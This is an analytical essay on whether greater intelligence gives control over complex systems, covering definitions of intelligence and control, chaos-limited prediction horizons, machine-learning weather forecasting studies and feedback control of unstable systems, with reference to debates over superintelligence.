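# Does greater intelligence give control over complex systems?

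## What intelligence, control and complex system mean here

Philosophers, systems theorists and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether greater intelligence gives control over complex systems. Some argue that people fail to control economies, ecosystems and societies mainly because human minds are too weak, and that a sufficiently intelligent human or AI could control them. Others argue that such systems would resist control by any agent, and that greater intelligence itself leads to disagreement, failed coordination and inconsistent behaviour.

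The first view descends from an idea of the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), he imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every body at one instant, and could use all of this in its calculations. For such an intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", and it would know the future as well as the past. Laplace thought human science approached this ideal only feebly, and gave Halley's comet as an example. Edmond Halley recognised the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 as one body and predicted its return for the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how far Jupiter and Saturn would disturb it, and put its closest approach to the sun near the start of April 1759. The prediction was very successful, but it gave Clairaut no means of delaying the comet. In Laplace's passage,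 the intelligence likewise has knowledge but takes no action.

The step from knowing to mastering is part of the current debate over superintelligence, meaning AI far above human ability. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, question the argument that if the world is as regular as Laplace supposed, a sufficiently intelligent agent should be able to exploit that regularity and excel at anything. They reply that some tasks leave little or no room to improve on human performance, such as tic-tac-toe, which people already play almost perfectly. Other tasks can't be done well by any agent, such as long-range forecasting of chaotic systems, where small measurement errors grow until they make the forecast useless.

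Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, think greater intelligence could achieve far more. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their "best wild guess" is that a superintelligence would need less than a week to work out the design language of DNA, and could then build life forms to order. They also write that nobody can predict the specifics of evolution "no matter how clever you are". *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review in Understanding AI, responds that the same is true of organisms, wars and elections, where even the cleverest planner has to wait for slow experiments. Neither the one-week estimate nor the claim that such systems are unpredictable rests on a measurement, and the two sides do not always mean the same thing by "intelligence" or "control".

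### Three ways to measure intelligence

The most general definition comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. After comparing ten definitions by psychologists, they settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turned the phrase into mathematics. An agent $\pi$ and an environment $\mu$ take turns: the agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. $V_\mu^\pi$ stands for the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, which never exceeds 1. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The agent's intelligence is then

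$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

where $E$ contains every computable environment whose rewards stay within that bound. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so one that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, comes out with a very low score, because it plays chess superbly and does nothing else. A crude program that keeps a table of which action paid off after which observation beats it, since almost every environment has some regularity for the table to catch. At the top stands AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs all computable environments against its experience and always picks the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI, or compute $\Upsilon$ exactly, because no program computes $K$.

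On this definition, "intelligence brings success" is nearly a truism, because $\Upsilon$ measures success averaged over environments. We can infer very little from it about success in any single environment. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which a questioner lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. "Yes" wins the note, and any intelligent player soon says it every time. Unknown to the player, the questioner will shoot anyone who says "Yes" in the thirteenth round, so a less intelligent player who never noticed the pattern may survive.

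Another of their examples shows a limit on what intelligence can achieve. The agent guesses how many heads will come up when two fair coins are tossed. Always guessing one is right half the time, while guessing at random among zero, one and two is right a third of the time. AIXI would do no better than an agent that always guesses one. They also describe a very complex environment that pays the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so its complexity is no obstacle. The dispute is therefore as much about the system as about the agent. It concerns the gap $V_\mu^*-V_\mu^\pi$ between the best result any policy could reach in a given system and the result a modest agent already gets. The gap is small for two coins and was large for chess, but the definition doesn't tell us how large it is for an economy.

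The number $\Upsilon$ is of little help here. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet performance in those at or below 100 bits almost completely determines the score. An economy surely takes more than 100 bits to describe, so an agent could raise its score without getting any better at running one. The score also depends on the "reference machine", roughly the programming language in which one measures complexity. Legg and Hutter knew this and expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines. But Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a perverse enough choice can bring AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum, or any computable policy's score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They call the measure "entirely subjective". The informal definition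 of intelligence, as the ability to achieve goals across many environments, avoids both objections and is the useful one for this dispute.

Human test scores measure something narrower. The original intelligence quotient was a child's mental age divided by the child's real age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a twelve-year-old scored 120. Modern tests fit scores to a bell curve with a mean of 100, so every score is a ranking within some group of people. The scores are informative, since people who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others (psychologists call this shared factor *g*). But as Legg and Hutter note, most of the tests set one-off problems and do not directly measure learning over time. Running a complex system is a long task that involves learning along the way. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, adds that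 journalists mislead readers when they grade AI by IQ tests or college entrance exams, which are designed for humans. Chen divides intelligence into the ability to predict and the ability to benefit from predictions. Clairaut could predict the comet's return but could hardly benefit from the prediction.

Researchers usually report an AI model's capability as its score on a set of tasks or, more roughly, as its size. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose replacing the "slippery" word intelligence with two concepts, capability and power. They expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations even when AI is very capable, but a reader can accept the distinction without accepting that forecast. A finding that larger models, or people with higher test scores, do better or worse at some task is evidence about general intelligence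 only to the extent that model size or test score also correlates with success at other tasks.

### Control, prediction, influence and dominance

Controlling a system means keeping a chosen variable within a chosen range despite disturbances. A thermostat holds a room near 20 degrees, even when someone opens a window or the weather changes, by switching the heating on when the temperature falls below a setting and off when the room is warm enough. It does this without a theory of heat or a forecast. It still needs a response strong enough for each disturbance (the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's principle of requisite variety), so it fails on a night too cold for the boiler. A thermostat would score near the bottom on any measure of intelligence as success across many environments, so control does not require intelligence.

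Conversely, a storm forecaster may know on Tuesday roughly where a hurricane will be on Thursday but can do nothing to move it. People who board up their windows because of the forecast control a different variable, the damage to their houses.

Influence is the power to change what a system does without being able to choose the result. An arsonist in a dry forest changes more of the landscape in an afternoon than a forester does in years, but where the fire stops depends on the wind. Legislators may have a milder form of the same problem. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025), a policy paper on AI regulation, argues that a rule is an intervention and never amounts to control, because firms reorganise around it and the harm can reappear elsewhere.

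Dominance means doing better than one's rivals, and it too can come without control. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives the example of Warren Buffett, who bought into Bank of America while the bank was in trouble and was twelve billion dollars richer six years later. He did better than almost every other investor without steering the stock market. Intelligence does not reliably bring dominance either. The Understanding AI reviewer observes that Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War but ended it with no significant political power, because their ideas needed resources that only governments could mobilise.

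Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, is harder to classify. Yudkowsky and Soares note in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* that a spectator cannot predict its moves against a human but can predict that it will win. This is control by the definition above, since the program keeps one variable, the result, where it was built to keep it, whatever the opponent tries. They expect the same of a superintelligence in the wider world. The reviewer objects that chess is a poor model for that world because both players see the whole board, the rules are few and fixed, and the sides start equal, so a small edge in skill decides the game.

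Control means control of particular variables. A central bank that keeps inflation near 2 per cent controls inflation, but not the price of bread or the date of the next recession. The claim that a superintelligence could, or could never, "control the economy" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which variables, how tightly and for how long.

### Complicated, chaotic and complex adaptive systems

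There is no standard definition of a complex system, as Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, acknowledge. They place complex systems between the clock, whose parts interact in simple and predictable ways, and the rolled dice, and list five marks: order without a central controller, properties that no single part has, effects out of proportion to causes, adaptation, and exchange with the surroundings. One of their examples is Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows traffic across the whole network because of the way drivers reroute themselves. No study of the road alone, or of one driver, would reveal this. (Once engineers understand the mechanism they can find the offending road and close it, so the example does not belong only to the pessimists.)

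It is better to define a complex system by its structure. It has many interacting parts, and studying each part separately does not reveal how they behave together. This definition leaves open how far anyone can predict or control such a system. Xu and colleagues write that complex systems are inherently unpredictable, since otherwise nobody would call them complex. If so, "complex systems defy prediction" is as much a truism as "intelligence brings success", and the dispute would be settled without evidence from real systems such as economies.

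Complicated, chaotic and complex systems are difficult in different ways. An airliner is complicated because it has an enormous number of parts, but engineers can analyse them separately and combine the analyses to work out how the aircraft will fly. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, is chaotic, which means that small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. It has two moving parts and obeys exact laws, yet if it is released twice from almost the same position, the two swings soon look quite different. Chaos does not by itself rule out control. *Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence*, a short essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that a fast enough vibration forces a double pendulum into a steady upright position.

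An economy is a complex adaptive system, meaning that its parts learn or change their behaviour in response to events, including the controller's own actions. Traders who read a forecast of falling prices may sell, for example, whereas publishing a hurricane's forecast track does not change its path. Paz holds that complicated and complex systems differ "in kind, not degree", and that enough information, expertise and computing power would master only the complicated ones. This is the pessimists' thesis, which Paz states without testing. These kinds of system also mix in practice. The atmosphere is complex and chaotic but not adaptive, and an economy behaves much like a machine in quiet periods.

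### Divergence and fragmentation

The pessimists' case also concerns the controllers, and this part of it requires distinguishing divergence from fragmentation. Divergence means that agents' beliefs, goals or behaviour grow more different. Fragmentation means that several agents, or the parts of one agent, stop acting together.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a reason to expect intelligent minds to diverge in their goals but not in their beliefs. They divide the work of intelligence into prediction and steering. Predictions are all tested against the same reality, so two minds that start from the same information should predict more alike as they improve. The condition about shared information is important, since real agents seldom start with the same evidence. Steering also requires a choice of outcome, which skill doesn't determine. Two generals on opposite sides of a war may be equally skilled,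 and gaining more skill would not make their aims more alike.

Divergence doesn't always lead to fragmentation, since people who want different things trade with one another every day. Fragmentation can also occur without divergence, as when every driver follows the same sound advice and takes the same road.

### The two arguments in premises

The argument against control runs as follows.

1. Control needs foresight: to keep a variable in range, an agent must know what its actions will lead to.
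2. Complex systems deny foresight beyond a short time.
3. Finite minds waste part of the foresight that remains.
4. The parts of a complex adaptive system react to the controller and so spoil the model on which it acted.
5. As agents grow more intelligent they fall out with one another, and each becomes less consistent in its own behaviour.

Therefore greater intelligence does not give control over complex systems.

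The argument for control has four premises.

1. Feedback replaces foresight: an agent that keeps measuring a system and correcting its deviations need not predict it far ahead.
2. Greater capability raises performance at running complex systems.
3. Intelligent agents can build institutions that coordinate them and make up for the limits of each.
4. Complete control is unnecessary, because an advantage over rivals is enough.

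Therefore greater intelligence does give control, or as much of it as matters.

The two sides start from contradictory premises about whether control requires prediction. Xu and colleagues call prediction the bridge between explaining a system and intervening in it, and say that a theory that predicts badly will probably fail as a guide to action. Control does not always require prediction, since a thermostat regulates a room's temperature without forecasting it. But prediction is still needed when a system responds slowly. A thermostat works because heat reaches the room within minutes, and if the boiler took a week to respond, it would need a weather forecast. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* disagree about the same question. Some hold that nobody can control a system further ahead than they can predict it. Others answer that chaotic systems are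 the steerable ones, because anyone who knows the present state and the laws can send such a system to a chosen state with an arbitrarily weak push. That answer still assumes very exact knowledge of the present.

*Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that the second premise proves too much. If unpredictability made planning hopeless, human beings would be impossible, yet humans plan with some success. This objection counts against the conclusion that intelligence is useless, but not against Heninger and Johnson's more careful claim that intelligence has diminishing returns and, in some domains, a low ceiling. The essay replies that nobody has shown that humanity has already used up the world's predictable structure, which is fair, though nobody has shown how much is left either.

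The third premise against control comes from the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon. He held that people decide with limited information, time and computing power (bounded rationality) and therefore settle for solutions that are good enough. Any finite mind has such limits, but a more intelligent one presumably wastes less of what it has. The premise therefore explains why control stays imperfect, but gives no reason to think more intelligence would fail to improve it. Only the fourth and fifth premises could show that greater intelligence brings no gain or makes matters worse.

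Simon's work also supports the other side. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, draw on it to explain markets, bureaucracies and democracy as arrangements by which limited minds manage a world too complex for any of them. Each compresses that world into something tractable. For example, a buyer can learn from the price of tin that it has become scarce without learning why. No individual had to become more intelligent for this to work. But the compression loses information, and institutions create new complexities that someone must then manage. Farrell and Shalizi themselves dismiss stories of an omnipotent AI.

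The fourth premise for control is about overcoming opposition, which is different from controlling a complex system. An agent with a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overcome all opposition, might rule a country and still be unable to keep the country's harvests or birth rate at the levels it wanted. Whether that counts against the premise depends on what one fears or hopes for from superintelligence. Someone who fears conquest can accept nearly all of the argument against control and still be worried, but a superintelligence would need control in the strict sense to fulfill the hope of an economy without recessions.

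## How far ahead a chaotic system can be predicted

Chaos theory provides the strongest mathematical support for the premise that complex systems cannot be predicted beyond a short time. Weather is a good test case because meteorologists can compare every forecast with what happened, and a forecast does not change the weather.

### The prediction horizon

Suppose a forecaster has a perfect model of a chaotic system but measures its present state with a small error $d_0$. The gap between the forecast and the real system then grows, on average, as

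$$d(t)=d_0\,e^{\lambda t}$$

where $t$ is time and $\lambda$, the Lyapunov exponent, is the average rate at which neighbouring states of the system separate. In a chaotic system $\lambda$ is positive, and the error doubles every $(\ln 2)/\lambda$. Let $a$ be the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. The forecast stays useful until $d(t)$ reaches $a$, and solving for that time gives

$$T=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{a}{d_0}$$

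If $a$ is the typical error of someone who always forecasts the long-run average, $T$ is the prediction horizon. (The formula is only rough at that point, because growth slows as the error approaches the full range of the system.)

If errors in a system double every two days, $\lambda$ is about 0.35 per day, and halving the starting error extends the prediction horizon by two days. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately amounts to about ten halvings, since $2^{10}=1{,}024$, so it extends the horizon by about 20 days. Measuring it a million times more accurately extends the horizon by about 40 days. Heninger and Johnson describe these as logarithmic returns. If the error instead grew in proportion to time, a thousandfold improvement in accuracy would make the horizon roughly a thousand times longer.

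With a perfect model, intelligence can help only by reducing the starting error, $d_0$. A more intelligent forecaster may build better instruments or infer more from the same readings, but the forecast horizon grows only logarithmically as $d_0$ shrinks, and $\lambda$ is a property of the system. *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (2025) reports a convention that useful forecasts reach no further than two or three Lyapunov times (a Lyapunov time is $1/\lambda$), which would be six to nine days in this example. The convention amounts to assuming a starting error between a seventh and a twentieth of the tolerable error, so it reflects ordinary measurement rather than a law of nature. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) points out that ordinary chaos sets no limit in principle, because each time the starting error shrinks by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7), the horizon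 extends by another Lyapunov time.

### A horizon that better measurement cannot move

For some fluids the limit is stricter. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz's three-equation model of chaos from 1963 obeys the formula above. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, Lorenz (1969) proposed that two slightly different states of certain fluids become, within a finite time, as different as two states picked at random, and that this time "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

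The reason is that the atmosphere moves on many scales at once. Errors in the position of a storm system double in about three days, errors in the clouds inside it double faster, and errors in the eddies inside the clouds faster still. The scales also act on one another, so an error in the eddies spreads to the clouds and from there to the storm. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, works through an example. A weather model divides the air into boxes and treats the air within each box as uniform. Suppose that this is its only source of error and that it forecasts storms well for seven days. Halving the boxes removes the old errors but leaves new ones at a smaller scale, which grow twice as fast, so the gain is only three and a half days. The next halving gains half as much again. Even with infinitely many halvings, the horizon is

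$$7\times\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\dots\right)=14\ \text{days}$$

The ratio of one half is Palmer's simplification. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, go through the classical argument with the ratio from turbulence theory. An error in eddies of one size takes about one turnover time, the time such an eddy needs to turn over once, to spoil the eddies twice as large. The turnover time shrinks as the two-thirds power of the eddy's size. If the largest eddies have turnover time $\tau_0$, an error that starts at an infinitely small scale reaches them after

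$$T=\tau_0\left(1+2^{-2/3}+2^{-4/3}+\dots\right)=\frac{\tau_0}{1-2^{-2/3}}\approx 2.7\,\tau_0$$

Both results follow from one general formula. Let the growth rate $\lambda(\delta)$ depend on the size $\delta$ of the error. Then

$$T=\int_{d_0}^{a}\frac{d\delta}{\lambda(\delta)\,\delta}$$

If $\lambda$ is constant, the integral is the earlier logarithm, which grows without limit as $d_0$ approaches zero. In turbulence, theory gives $\lambda(\delta)\approx\epsilon/\delta^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the rate at which energy enters the flow. The integral is then $(a^2-d_0^2)/2\epsilon$, which never exceeds $a^2/2\epsilon$. Small errors grow so fast that making an already small initial error smaller barely extends the forecast.

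Errors smaller than the tiniest eddies do still grow at a constant rate, so in principle a forecaster could return to the logarithmic formula by measuring below that scale. Valadão and colleagues show why this is hopeless in practice. Take a wind of ten metres a second and eddies a kilometre across, which turn over in about 100 seconds. By their formula, gaining another 100 seconds in this way would require a starting error smaller than the wind speed by a factor with more than 13,000 digits. Long before that, the forecaster would run into thermal noise, the random jostling of molecules. The team simulated pairs of flows that started in exactly the same state and differed only in their later jostling. From the growth rates they derive that the jostling reaches the largest eddies within roughly one of those eddies' turnover times. A perfect measurement of the present would not save the forecast,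 because the jostling goes on after the measurement. (Their simulation tracks only how energy passes between scales, with no layout in space, so it demonstrates the mechanism and gives no figure in days for the real atmosphere.)

It is less certain how far Lorenz's result applies to the atmosphere. In his model the horizon is finite only if the energy of the flow doesn't fall off too fast towards small scales. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* reports the main objection, which is that Lorenz used an equation for two-dimensional flow but emphasised results with an energy distribution that doesn't suit such flow at the scale of storm systems. The mismatch matters because predictability seems to have an intrinsic limit in three-dimensional turbulence but not in two-dimensional turbulence, according to Snyder's summary of the theory in *On the predictability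 of flows with many scales* (2004). The atmosphere's largest motions are nearly two-dimensional, since the air is some ten kilometres deep and thousands wide. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) argues from two-dimensional equations that interactions among many small motions can make the large ones more predictable. Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the finite horizon was a rigorous property of the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion.

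### Why superintelligence would not be omniscient

Heninger and Johnson's case against unlimited intelligence relies only on ordinary chaos, not Lorenz's stronger result. They define a superintelligence as an agent that obeys the laws of physics but can have any amount of cognitive ability, computing power and memory, so any limit on it also applies to every less capable agent. Their argument has four premises.

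1. Every agent is uncertain about the present state of the world, and no agent can remove all of that uncertainty.
2. A chaotic system amplifies small uncertainties exponentially.
3. Beyond some horizon, therefore, no agent can reliably predict what such a system will do in detail.
4. An agent that cannot predict better cannot plan much better.

Therefore some skills have a low ceiling, and in chaotic systems extra intelligence brings diminishing returns.

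A more intelligent agent could reduce some sources of uncertainty, such as imprecise instruments, rounding errors, and theories applied outside the conditions in which they have been tested, but thermal noise and quantum effects would remain. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) shows how quickly these effects become important. Each time a pinball hits one of the round disks on the table, the uncertainty in its position grows about fivefold. After twelve bounces, the uncertainty has grown by a factor of $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, which is enough to take it from the width of an atom to the width of a disk. Measuring the ball's position a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about four bounces. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents even that gain, because measuring the position more precisely makes the velocity less certain, and the forecast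 fails after a similar number of bounces.

The argument about prediction is sound, but the step from prediction to planning is much weaker. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* calls that step a non sequitur, because the calculation describes a ball among disks with no player, and so doesn't show how well anyone could play. Another commenter, replying to Heninger and Johnson, notes that experts keep the ball where they can act on it and away from the chaotic part of the table. Heninger says much the same about how players improve, but takes it as evidence for the ceiling. It seems to me better evidence that forecasting and playing are different skills.

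### The weather as a test

For sixty years, estimates of how far ahead weather can be predicted have stayed within a few weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the familiar two-week figure to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model. Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, started with errors at small scales, which reach full size within a fraction of a day and, after a day or so, produce errors of about one degree in temperature and one metre a second in wind at larger scales. These larger-scale errors double every three days, so he concluded that there was "an absolute limit of a few weeks". Vonich and Hakim also review later simulations that compare two nearly identical atmospheres, in which the difference stops growing after about 17 days in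 the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

Actual forecasts fall short of this. Heninger and Johnson wrote in 2023 that after about ten days, the big simulations do worse than a guess based on the local climate record. Forecasts have improved linearly, which they guess is because exponentially growing computing power has been applied to an exponentially harder problem. According to Palmer, machine-learning models, which learn from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics, had reached skill comparable to that of the simulations by 2024.

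Vonich and Hakim used one of these models, GraphCast, to test how far ahead a forecast could reach from the best possible starting state. They ran forecasts from 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. They started each forecast from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and measured its error against ERA5's record of the weather that followed. They then calculated how every number in the starting state had contributed to the error, adjusted the state slightly to reduce the error, and repeated the process many times. They began with two-day forecasts and lengthened them in steps to 14 days. For 61 of the starting times, they used more precise arithmetic and continued to 32 days.

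The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in such reconstructions, yet they cut the average forecast error at ten days by 86 per cent. The worst case improved by 77 per cent. In the longer runs, the error at 15 days was about the same as that of an ordinary GraphCast forecast at five days. Forecasts stayed above the usual threshold for practical skill until day 27.5, and some measurable skill lasted until day 33.

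None of these was a forecast in the ordinary sense, because the method needs the weather of the following weeks in order to find the starting state. Vonich and Hakim say plainly that they have no way of finding such states in real time. The adjusted states also worked much less well in a second machine-learning model, Pangu-Weather, where the improvement peaked at 21 per cent on day four, against 62 per cent in GraphCast on the same day. Some of the adjustment must therefore have compensated for GraphCast's own faults. (Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data, which explains some of the gap.)

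These models may also lack the butterfly effect. Palmer describes an experiment in which Tobias Selz and George Craig shrank the starting errors a thousandfold. The small-scale errors then grew rapidly in physics-based models, as Lorenz's theory predicts, but not in Pangu-Weather. Vonich and Hakim accept that GraphCast lacks this rapid growth too, although it is chaotic and its errors double in about a day. They argue that in the real atmosphere, as in GraphCast, small-scale errors may affect the large scales only weakly. Their evidence is that their forecasts tracked real weather, not another simulation. Durran and Gingrich (2014) give this some support by suggesting that large-scale errors may often be what limits regional forecasts.

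A follow-up study has weakened the 30-day result. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state unchanged and made small corrections to GraphCast itself, fitted separately to each of 36 starting dates. This reduced the error over ten days by 76 per cent, compared with 79 per cent from adjusting the starting state and 80 per cent from doing both. A better fit to the record is therefore not enough to tell whether the starting state or the model was wrong. When they accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast, adjusting the starting state alone improved GraphCast's forecasts by 31 per cent and Pangu-Weather's by 21 per cent.

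When Vonich and Hakim allowed a separate correction to the model for each day of a ten-day forecast, the error fell by 87 per cent, but a method that flexible can fit chance features of those ten days. They are now less sure that the 30-day forecasts are evidence of a longer intrinsic limit, and ask where "meaningful shadowing" ends and overfitting begins. The two-week figure is open to doubt, but nobody has yet replaced it. Even the optimistic reading adds only two or three weeks, which required knowledge of the future, though a better model might add more.

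### Room below the ceiling

A limit on prediction reduces the value of greater intelligence only if current forecasts are already close to that limit. Xu and colleagues recommend comparing current skill with the limit before spending money on better forecasting methods. For day-to-day weather, the gap looks small. Vonich and Hakim cite an estimate that reducing the errors in forecasts' starting conditions to a tenth of today's level would extend useful forecasts in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. A superintelligent forecaster might give people several more days of warning before a storm, which could save many lives, but it could not predict the date of a storm next year.

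This result does not apply to other tasks. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay objects that it conflates two claims, that a superintelligence would not be omniscient and that it would have little room to outdo people. He imagines an AI equal to ten trillion unusually capable humans, each thinking a hundred times faster than normal, and argues that it would far surpass humanity at most things even though it could not forecast next year's storms. Another commenter suggests asking such a system for plans that do not depend on unpredictable events. Both replies seem right, though neither establishes how many valuable goals can be reached with such plans. Many engineering goals can. Forecasting social events has the added difficulty that people react to the forecasts.

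An agent can also act on probabilities when it cannot predict events. Weather centres typically run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states. Depending on the state of the atmosphere, these forecasts spread apart sooner on some days than on others, and the sooner they do, the shorter the prediction horizon. Palmer describes how relief agencies used to wait for a disaster to happen, but now send food, medicine and shelter before they know whether one will, once its forecast probability passes a threshold chosen in advance.

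### When the statistics are predictable, and when they are not

Forecasters can predict averages further ahead than they can predict the weather on individual days. Two years ahead, they can predict that July in Paris will be warmer than January, but not whether it will rain on a given day. Heninger and Johnson concede that for relatively simple chaotic systems, the statistics of the motion are predictable even when its path is not, and that a superintelligence might predict them better than people can.

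In his 1975 paper, Lorenz distinguished two kinds of climate prediction. The first is predicting how the statistics of the weather will change over time, for example whether next winter will be colder than usual. This can work when part of the system changes slowly. Sea surface temperature varies more slowly than the weather above it, so knowing it may help a forecaster predict the coming season. The second is predicting how the statistics would differ under a different condition, such as twice as much carbon dioxide in the air. This does not require predicting the order in which states of the atmosphere will occur. The second kind is more useful to an agent that wants to control something, because it connects an action to its average effect.

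Chaos can also make a system's statistics unpredictable. In multistable chaos, a system has two or more lasting patterns of behaviour, each with its own averages, and the starting state determines which one it follows. If the starting states that lead to different patterns are too close together for the forecaster to tell apart, the forecaster cannot say which averages will apply. In non-stationary chaos, the averages drift unpredictably, so a long record of the past is a poor guide to the future. Heninger and Johnson point out that in these cases an agent cannot even produce a typical example of what the system will do. A few regularities may remain, such as the way a turbulent fluid divides its energy among eddies of different sizes, and a superintelligence might find some that people have missed.

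It is hard to tell whether a real system is of this kind. Lorenz called a system intransitive if it has more than one possible permanent climate, and almost intransitive if it stays in one climate for a long time and then switches to another without an outside cause. Laboratory experiments with fluid in a rotating pan produce both single and multiple climates. Lorenz reported a conjecture that the Earth is almost intransitive, with ice ages and the warm periods between them as its two climates, but the computers of 1975 were far too slow to test it. A more recent account on Encyclopedia.pub says that the atmosphere mixes chaos with order and that its multistability varies over time, so some of its behaviour can be predicted much more than two weeks ahead.

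Lorenz also argued that while such a system remains in one climate, the next decade is easy to predict, since it will probably resemble the last. But decades that are so alike are a poor sample of everything the system can do. This is a problem for anyone trying to manage the system, because a forecaster who has studied only those decades will have trouble working out the long-run effect of a change.

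## Control by feedback, without long-range prediction

Balancing a stick upright on the palm suggests that people can control a system without predicting it far ahead, so limits on forecasting don't always limit control. Nobody can tell at a glance which way an upright stick will fall, but with practice most people can keep one up for a while by watching it and moving their hand.

### The feedback loop

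Feedback control means repeatedly measuring a system and correcting its deviation from a target. In their review *Control Principles of Complex Networks*, Liu and Barabási (2015) give the example of the centrifugal governor, which James Watt used to hold steam engines at a steady speed. The engine spins two balls around an axis. When it runs too fast, the balls swing outwards and reduce the flow of steam, and when it slows, they drop back and let more in. Engineers had been using the governor for some eighty years when James Clerk Maxwell published the first definitive mathematical description of it in 1868.

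The review also works through the stick. Let $x$ be the horizontal position of its top, $u$ the position of the hand, $L$ the stick's length and $g$ the acceleration of gravity. If all the mass sits at the top and the stick leans only slightly, then

$$\ddot x=\frac{g}{L}\,(x-u)$$

With the hand still, a small lean grows exponentially at the rate $\sqrt{g/L}$. For a one-metre stick it doubles about every 0.22 seconds. (The stick is unstable, not chaotic, but small errors grow in the same way.) Now suppose the hand follows the rule $u=(1+k)x+cv$, where $v$ is the velocity of the top. Substituting this gives

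$$\ddot x=-\frac{g}{L}\,(kx+cv)$$

which is the equation of a damped spring. For any positive $k$ and $c$ the stick returns to upright. The rule uses the present position and velocity, and contains no forecast.

A real hand corrects the stick only after a delay. If that delay is $\tau$ seconds, no choice of $k$ and $c$ can balance a stick shorter than $g\tau^2/2$, the distance an object falls in that time. For a delay of 0.2 seconds, roughly a human reaction time, the limit is about 20 centimetres, so a broom is easier to balance than a pencil. A more intelligent balancer could get below the limit by predicting how the stick will move during the delay. Control therefore does need prediction, but only as far ahead as the feedback delay.

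With a one-centimetre stick, a measurement error grows about 500-fold in 0.2 seconds, so even a perfect model would be of little use without extremely precise measurements. Feedback works well when its delay is short compared with the prediction horizon.

### What a controller can reach and what it can see

Engineers call a system controllable if some sequence of inputs can drive it from any starting state to any chosen state in finite time. This demands less than control as defined earlier, since the system may leave the chosen state immediately, but it also demands more, since it covers every variable at once. In the 1960s Rudolf Kalman found a test for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes. Write the system as $\dot{\mathbf x}=A\mathbf x+B\mathbf u$, where $\mathbf x$ lists its $N$ variables, $A$ describes how they act on one another and $B$ describes which of them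 the inputs push directly. The system is controllable exactly when

$$\operatorname{rank}\,[\,B,\;AB,\;A^2B,\;\dots,\;A^{N-1}B\,]=N$$

The columns of $B$ are the directions in which the inputs push the state directly. The columns of $AB$ are the directions the inputs reach through one step of the system's dynamics, and so on. The rank is the number of these directions that are independent.

The stick has two variables, position and velocity, so

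$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\ g/L&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0\\ -g/L\end{pmatrix},\qquad [B,\;AB]=\begin{pmatrix}0&-g/L\\ -g/L&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The last matrix has rank 2, so the stick is controllable. The hand changes the velocity directly, and the velocity changes the position.

Two sticks of equal length, side by side on the same palm, fail the test. The difference between their positions obeys $\ddot x_d=(g/L)\,x_d$, which does not include the hand's position. If the sticks start at different angles, no juggler can balance both, however skilled. If one stick is a millimetre longer than the other, the pair passes the test, but the sticks respond so similarly that the hand would have to make very large and almost perfectly precise movements to correct the difference.

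A system is observable if someone who knows its dynamics can work out all its variables from the ones they measure. For the stick, measuring the position of the top is enough, because you can calculate its velocity from successive positions. Intelligence is valuable here because reasoning can take the place of sensors. Liu and Barabási describe a set of linked chemical reactions with eleven substances, in which three well-chosen concentrations are enough to infer the other eight. But if a variable has no effect on the measurements, reasoning can't recover it from them.

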